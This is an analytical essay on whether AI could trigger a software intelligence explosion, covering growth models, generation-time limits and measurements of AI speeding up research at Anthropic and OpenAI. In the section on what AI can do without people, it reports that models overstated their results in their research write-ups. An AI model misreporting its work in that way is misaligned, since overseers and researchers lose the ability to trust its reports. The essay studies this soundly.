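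Choosing experiments better could produce a large gain, but only once. Suppose one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement. A researcher with perfect judgement would run only that one and get 20 times as many improvements from the same chips, but after that better judgement could add nothing. Ideas would meanwhile keep getting harder to find. There is little evidence about the size of the gain. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Those comparisons don't show how many experiments the better decisions would save.

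More efficient code is the strongest of the three replies because its effect can compound. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of model ability. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles effort whatever the elasticity σ, so the condition is again r > 1.

This works only if experiments don't have to keep up with better models. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but developers also use them to train stronger models on the same chips. If experiments must match those stronger models, the number a company can run stays the same, as Chan and colleagues note. A developer could avoid this by holding its models' ability constant for a while and looking only for ways to reach it with less computing power. That would produce Ord's "labour explosion",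 but the researchers wouldn't necessarily be cleverer.

Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, mostly because it judges that unlimited superhuman researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone delivers a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, despite computing bottlenecks.

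### The ceiling set by tasks that need people

Those arguments assume that AI can do all the research. Before full automation, the tasks that only people can do set another ceiling, even if computing power is unlimited. Tadepalli models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. The most that L human researchers can then achieve, with unlimited AI labour to help them, is

L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

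Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, not between computing power and labour. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can move to the remaining 10%, and each of those tasks gets ten times as much human work. If research needs every task in fixed proportions (σ near zero), output rises at most tenfold. At a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from an economic model by Epoch AI, plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others, and the ceiling is about 370 times the human-only level.

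The limit on output rises steeply as the last few tasks are automated. With half the tasks automated, it is 2 times the human-only level if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is near zero, and about 6 times if σ is 0.61. With 99% automated, the limits are 100 and about 134,000 times. These limits assume infinite AI labour, and a finite amount falls well short of them. If AI supplies 100 times as much labour as the human staff and 90% of tasks are automated, output at a σ of 0.61 is about 68 times the human-only level, compared with a limit of about 370. With σ near zero, that limit would be 10. Nobody has measured σ for research tasks, so choosing between these two limits requires an assumption.

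### Capability and efficiency must both improve

In this model, research output rises with AI's capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency, which is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the added AI labour goes to tasks AI could already do, and the tasks only humans can do limit research output. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour spreads over more tasks, and total output can never exceed the human and AI labour combined. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

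Tadepalli gives each kind of progress its own version of r. The efficiency return is how many times the supply of AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The capability return is how many times the human-task ceiling doubles for the same increase in research. Both must be above 1.

Tadepalli calculated an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, by comparing two growth rates. Software efficiency at a fixed standard of performance has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and staff numbers at leading AI companies have risen about 2.4-fold a year.

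The capability return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It depends mainly on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, judging by how long the tasks in METR's collection take.

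To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. The return for efficiency exceeded 1 in 56% of draws, the return for capability in 85%, and both in 49%. Only efficiency fell short in 37% of draws, and only capability in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects ranges chosen to span the published evidence. A steadier finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

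The central value of 1.07 depends on how Tadepalli averaged four conflicting estimates of efficiency progress. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models at a fixed score on a science test, which alone would give a return of about 1.4. A sixth goes to the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, which alone would give about 0.1. If hardware stopped growing, that low estimate might be the most relevant, in which case an explosion would be impossible.

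The capability return is less certain than it looks, because the estimate of how much work each doubling automates is based on 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks as short as one hour lowers the return to about 1.4, as does setting σ to zero, and doing both lowers it to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

The model counts the computing power that AI researchers run on but leaves out what training runs and experiments need. It therefore allows an explosion in cases that Whitfill and Wu's full-size version would rule out. Adding a requirement for experiments could lower the 49% but not raise it.

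### The strength of the whole loop

Researchers may not need to measure each bottleneck separately if they can measure the strength of the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues draw the loop as a chain of links, each with its own elasticity. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a path gives that path's strength, and adding the strengths of all the paths gives the loop's total strength. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating on its own when a 1% rise in efficiency raises the yearly amount of new improvement by more than 1% across all paths combined.

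In an invented example, a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.9%. Multiplying these gives this path a strength of 0.72. Efficiency also affects the flow directly, because past ideas help with new ones but use up the easiest. With an idea-difficulty exponent β of 0.5, this direct effect is 0.5. The total is 1.22, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of experiments halves the link from capability to improvements, the path weakens to 0.36 and the total drops to 0.86. Every bottleneck weakens some link in this way, and because the links are multiplied, one very weak link can disable the loop.

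The threshold of 15% more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from three such links. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so doubling the effort has doubled the efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort in turn, which requires about 15% per point. AI's actual contribution is estimated at 9% per point. Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that increase over the 16 points that Claude models gained after February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineers' labour is also only one part of research, so research as a whole would gain less.

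The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every kind of software progress is counted. Using that figure instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. The threshold could just as easily be higher than 15%. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The calculation doesn't contradict Tadepalli's, because it concerns the loop's present strength, while Tadepalli's concerns where current trends would eventually lead.

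### Narrow and broad capabilities

A loop that passes the threshold could still stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper would not quite double overall efficiency, and improving it further would achieve almost nothing. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the part that is holding it back. This weakens another of Forethought's arguments, that developers need only one route to better AI that uses little computing power, because such routes may run out first.

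As Chalmers noticed, the loop could also accelerate without making AI much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capabilities, which feed the loop by helping to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, efficiency gains must keep carrying over to them. In the example with a total of 1.22, suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the link from efficiency to broad capabilities by 0.3%. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.92, so their growth slows while progress in algorithms speeds up.

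Data could cause such a split. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents working on AI can test a change, see at once whether it helped and learn from the result. In biology, feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive. A narrow acceleration would probably still reach mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answers. It could also broaden if a narrow system discovered, for instance, how to learn from far fewer examples. The 15% threshold can't separate these outcomes well, because the benchmarks behind it favour tasks whose answers are easy to check.

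## How the time between generations limits the speed

In the continuous growth equations used in this debate, each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a better training method speeds up research only after a company has trained a model with it and put the model to work. This delay hardly matters for ordinary growth, just as a savings account earns only slightly more if interest compounds daily instead of monthly. It matters much more when the equations produce a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability becomes infinite. The six-year explosion in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) is such an asymptote.

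Ord argues that such results depend on the generation time, which the equations leave out. This is the time between one system and the successor it helps to build. Unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation adds.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equations based on Jones's law, acceleration always leads to an asymptote, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. This isn't true of growth in general. Ord's counterexample is

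dA/dt = A · log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which rises linearly with the number of doublings so far. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take roughly a half, a third and a quarter of a year. The total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. Ten doublings take about 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5. The result is a double exponential, which eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but is still finite on every date.

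The roboticist Hans Moravec had already explored this boundary in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which supposes that computers produce all new knowledge. Growth is then exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but reaches infinity in finite time if computing power rises with the square of knowledge. The follow-up, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), shows that growth is double exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge times its logarithm, and that squaring the logarithm makes growth reach infinity in finite time again.

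Ord thinks A · log A could describe a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from one another. But in continuous equations, the range between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow, and progress could easily leave it if researchers duplicate work or new ideas become harder to find. The range is much wider when improvement comes in steps.

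### Why infinity needs ever shorter steps

If A grows continuously at the rate dA/dt = A², starting from A = 2, it reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If the system instead adds A² only once per unit of time, when a new generation is ready, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. That is still faster than exponential, but A can't become infinite, because only finitely many steps fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

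The exception is a process whose generations shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord's theorem is that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so capability is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling however many generations there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish before some date, and their combined gains exceed every finite level.

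Extra success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. In one of Ord's examples, the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from A = 1, four loops take about two months and raise A to a number with 620 digits, but A never becomes infinite. In another example, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. Here A reaches infinity after about 101 months, but after 13 months and a million loops it has gained only about 14. The presence of an asymptote is therefore a poor measure of danger.

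*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements that arrive at random, more often as software gets better, with no minimum wait between them. Progress in the model still reaches infinity whenever r is above 1, but the date is uncertain. In the paper's illustration, the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months away with 90% probability if each improvement is 1%, and between 9.7 and 31.9 months away if each is a doubling.

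### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The standard example of shrinking generation times comes from the AI theorist Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, AI does the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes 2 years, the second 1 year, the third 6 months, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so infinitely many doublings would happen within that period.

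*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) used continuous equations and a slower starting pace. It assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and that spending on AI adds artificial members to that community. If one year's spending could buy, at starting prices, the equivalent of the whole human community, the equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending they took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations fail near that point, and forecast instead that the scientific community's capacity could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case.

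If no doubling in Ord's version can take less than a month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. At the end of year 4, when the original version reaches infinity, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast. Growth has become exponential again, at 24 times its original pace, so speed never becomes infinite.

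In this example the generation time equals the doubling time because every loop doubles speed. The two usually differ, since the doubling time is the generation time divided by the number of doublings per loop. Suppose every loop takes three months, and successive loops multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and is heading for zero. But the generation time is still three months, and after a year capability is about 33,000 times its starting level. A falling doubling time is a sign of acceleration, but it doesn't mean that an asymptote is coming.

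A fixed delay has the same effect in Jones's equation. In a second model by Li and colleagues, research depends on the AI that a company deployed some months ago, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on its latest software. During the first delay period, the AI doing the research is already fixed, so progress is finite. The next period starts from that finite level, so its progress is finite too, and the same holds for every later period. With r at about 1.39 and software at first doubling roughly every 4.5 months, the equation without a delay reaches infinity after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, software has improved only about tenfold by then. Growth with the delay is still explosive by any normal standard, since the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements also take effect immediately.

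### How long the actual loops take

The shortest loop changes the prompts and software around a model but not its weights. Ord puts the time between generations in this loop at seconds. In practice the minimum is probably longer, because an agent has to try a change on real tasks to learn whether it helped, and some of those tasks take hours. Any gains are also likely to run out soon, because the underlying model stays the same.

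Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Ord lists it as a separate loop but doesn't give a duration. Much fine-tuning is now reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. The model has to finish an attempt before the computer can grade it, so the loop's minimum duration should increase as the tasks get longer.

A full training run took about three months in early 2025, and one to two years passed between releases of frontier models, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Both figures may well have fallen since. A run has a minimum length because training is a long sequence of updates, each starting from the weights the last one produced, and more chips can shorten each update only up to a point.

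Forethought nonetheless concludes that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating. It assumes that software has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, a company must also halve its training time. It can do this by using a sixth doubling of efficiency to shorten the training run instead of training a more capable model. Needing six doublings instead of five makes the acceleration about 20% slower. The delay is longer if full automation arrives before training runs have become shorter. In one case from Forethought's simple simulation, progress becomes infinite after 5 months without retraining, after 10 months if training runs initially take 30 days, and after 16 months if they initially take 100 days.

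These figures are useful for the early part of an explosion, but they can't settle the dispute about asymptotes. The 20% estimate assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, and the simulation lets the AI improve continuously while it retrains, so neither includes a minimum training time. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if a company can't spread training across enough chips.

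Small models need shorter training runs, so the first fully automated loop may be much faster than the loop at the frontier. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that a model might train its own successor from start to finish "within a year or two". Clark meant a proof of concept below the frontier, since frontier models cost far more and take a great deal of human work.

Chips have the longest time between generations. Davidson and colleagues' *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes improving chip technology from making more chips. A new design for an existing manufacturing process should take much less time than a new process. Ord estimates that a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, would take decades. AI could shorten the research, but people or robots would still have to build the machines and factories.

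The time limit that matters most is the length of the shortest improvement cycle that still offers substantial gains. If prompts and fine-tuning soon stop helping until there is a new base model, that cycle is a full training run, which takes at least weeks or months. If fine-tuning can keep adding new abilities to an old model, the cycle could take as little as days.

### What a floor changes in practice

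Progress can be very rapid even if the time between generations has a floor. Ord considers it plausible that AI progress would start at its human-driven exponential pace, accelerate as automation shortened the loop, and settle into a much faster exponential at the floor before physical or other limits flattened it. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. The theorem alone gives that forecast little support, because it rules out only infinite growth.

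Readers of Forethought's newsletter made a similar point when it carried Ord's article. One noted that infinite growth is impossible because nothing can happen faster than the Planck time, the shortest meaningful interval in physics, but that this still leaves some 50 orders of magnitude of room to speed up. Generation times that started at a month and kept halving would take about 165 loops to reach the Planck time, all within two months. Another reader asked why anyone should care, since AI would pass beyond human understanding long before any singularity. A third wanted a model of many competing lineages instead of one. The first two comments are right that the length of the minimum generation time matters much more than whether a minimum exists. If each loop doubles capability, a minimum of one month allows a gain of about 4,000-fold a year, while a minimum of one week allows more than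 a quadrillion-fold.

The generation time also determines how large each step is at a given pace. Suppose AI makes ten years' worth of progress in one year. With a six-month loop, that progress comes in two steps of five years each, and with a one-month loop, in twelve steps of ten months each. Ord warns that large jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. Short loops have smaller steps, but testing slows them down more. If development stops for two weeks of testing after every generation, the six-month loop slows by about 8% and the one-month loop by a third, so a developer with short loops has more to gain from skipping the tests.

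Inspection also requires a moment when the successor exists but isn't yet doing research. The end of a full training run provides one, but continual fine-tuning and changes to the surrounding software may not. A company could gain as much from these changes as from a new generation, with no obvious time to inspect the system.

Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times for full training runs and for reinforcement learning. Other options he mentions are monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses. Jeong Seung-pil (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that Chan and colleagues propose placing inspectors permanently inside AI companies and creating a way to reduce or suspend development. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated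 AI research.

Regulators couldn't rely on growth figures to decide when to act. Ord points out that if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continued, capability would stay finite forever, even though it would look as if it were approaching an asymptote. Some measures can also become infinite harmlessly. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, even if it is no better at anything else.

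Large steps make acceleration harder to detect in time. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish accelerating from steady progress with a 5% error rate, in their model without a minimum wait. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 7 months and leaves about 10 months before the model reaches infinity. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two months. The calculation assumes that the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows in advance both the initial pace and the exact acceleration to test for, but an outside regulator would have much less information.

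## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

AI companies hold most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up their research, and they publish little of it. METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR says the multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers, and METR is unsure how well it applies to other work.

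### How METR measured the pace

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the public notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, a method from exam design. A statistical fit gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best predict all the results. An exam board can use the same method to compare a pupil who took only the hard papers with one who took only the easy ones, provided enough other pupils took both. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, as the companion notes *Epoch AI* warn.

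On this scale, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the noise in one version of the analysis. In other versions, METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's scores from before October 2025 may understate how good its models were, which would mean the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so their high earlier scores could hide part of a real acceleration. There isn't enough public data to tell which is right. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so comparisons among the newest models depend on the few tests that are still hard.

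Another worry is that the data show a single jump and not a faster pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the released models alone could show one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that account, because they continue along the steeper line. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a combination, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. That would imply slower progress from now on than if the gains came from a steeper slope alone, since the jump happens only once.

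Whether the figure is above or below 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a warning threshold, which is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In the public version of an August document, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the real figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.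 An index with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether they had, because that range includes values on both sides of 2.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more when the pace first rose in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

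The 80% is a judgement, and readers can't check the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what is missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says this information could help other developers speed up, which is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot about what works from a good measure of algorithmic progress.

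METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed their work. It also noted that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. None of this is a reason to think the estimate is biased, but the public case for the 80% rests mostly on METR's reputation.

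A change in training methods could also explain the acceleration, without any help from AI. In 2024 companies began to train reasoning models, which learn through large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on the public index to April of that year, at about the time these models arrived. After METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. So each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic's acceleration could be the same change in training methods arriving later. The frontier is not moving about four times as fast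 as before 2024, as it would be if AI assistance had produced a second doubling on top of the first.

This objection fits METR's own view that non-AI factors contributed at the start. The lasting faster pace doesn't refute it either, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. METR would presumably have to answer it with the redacted measures, which might separate gains in reinforcement learning from gains elsewhere. The public evidence establishes the acceleration fairly well, but its cause much less so.

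### Why output of code overstates research speed

Anthropic's own figures show gains much larger than a doubling. With Claude writing most of the company's new code, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the code for a small AI training run without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

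Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, the company would probably have left most of these useful fixes undone and built its next model anyway.

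Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. Suppose it takes up 40% of their time, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. A ten-hour job still needs six hours of other work, plus half an hour of coding, so the engineer works about 1.5 times as fast. Some of the other work may also take longer, since people have to review what Claude writes.

The training-speed test avoids the problem of counting lines of code, but it measures a narrow skill. The goal and scoring are fixed in advance, and a 52-fold gain is possible only because the starting code runs far below the hardware's limit. Engineers have already tuned the code behind a frontier training run, so it has much less room for improvement.

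Asking staff how much faster they work has its own problems. In Anthropic's March poll of 130 researchers, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if this figure described the speed of all their labour, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI in return for staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post considers this very unlikely, and Anthropic itself expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below 4. In May, METR (2026) called an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because people are bad at estimating such things.

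### OpenAI's pretraining record

Prediction error is a more direct measure of the models themselves. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives this figure for OpenAI's models since 2022, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

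Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7. A company would get from 0.76 to the middle of that range in about five months at the new rate, compared with a little over three years at the old rate.

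The sevenfold acceleration could come from a backlog of ordinary human research rather than from AI improving itself. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around March in much the same way. The numbers fit this explanation well. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and if the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 had been spread evenly over the roughly three and a half years since, it would have averaged about 0.04 a year, which is twice the old trend rather than seven times. AI may have helped OpenAI catch up, but the loss curve would look much the same if it hadn't. Pachocki puts an AI-driven "avalanche" of pretraining advances in the future, possibly as soon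 as 2027.

The measurement is also open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so per-token averages from before and after the change may not be comparable.

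Even a perfect measure of loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Conversely, OpenAI's loss has now broken its trend while two capability indices haven't, and METR is looking for reasons, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, whether for a longer answer or for more working before it. Until someone explains the gap, the factor of seven shouldn't go into capability forecasts.

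In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve and wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates have usually been too high. This supports METR's view that bigger training runs don't explain the acceleration. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a company may need to run an enormous number of experiments to find an algorithm that lets the final training run use little computing power.

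### What AI can do without people

None of these measurements separates AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's direct test of replacement. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they had already learned of the method from their training data.

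The test is hard and covers only one discovery. It compares the models with a published human success, and nobody counted the researchers who looked for something similar and failed. A fairer comparison might give a few dozen human teams the same budget and deadline. Still, to replace its researchers, a company would need AI that could regularly make discoveries like this one, and these models weren't close to doing that.

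Kirgis and colleagues found a similar limit in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Their agents worked on two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These failures are consistent with METR's doubling. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test ideas, but people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The speed-up of 2026 therefore comes mostly from people handing the execution over to AI. How much further it can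 go depends on how soon AI can take over the judging as well. The overstated write-ups suggest that this may take longer than the coding did, since a researcher who can't trust an agent's account of its results has to check them.

### From a doubling to superintelligence within a year

METR's estimate led one of its own staff to a much more alarming conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument has five steps:

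1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.
2. Training compute isn't growing any faster, so better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. They must therefore be arriving 2 to 3 times as fast.
3. Finding algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the gain in labour needed to keep up the pace is higher, perhaps 10 times.
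5. Better models will speed up researchers even more, so the acceleration will compound.

The tenfold gain means each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Cotra stresses that this is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

The arithmetic in steps 2 and 3 is correct, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. If algorithms supplied a share s of past progress, then for overall progress to be x times as fast, algorithmic progress must be 1 + (x − 1)/s times as fast. If labour and experiments have equal weight, the gain in labour is the square of that number. The table applies this calculation to three of METR's figures, first assuming that algorithms supplied 50% of past progress and then 80%. The 80% is an illustrative value for Kaplan's remark that algorithms dominate.

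| Overall speed-up | Gain in labour if algorithms supplied half | Gain in labour if algorithms supplied 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 21 | 11 |

These gains are all for the start of the acceleration, before the adjustment for ideas getting harder to find, and they assume that AI caused the whole speed-up. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff as support for a gain of about 10. The staff now put it at about 12, but METR and Redwood Research distrust this kind of evidence.

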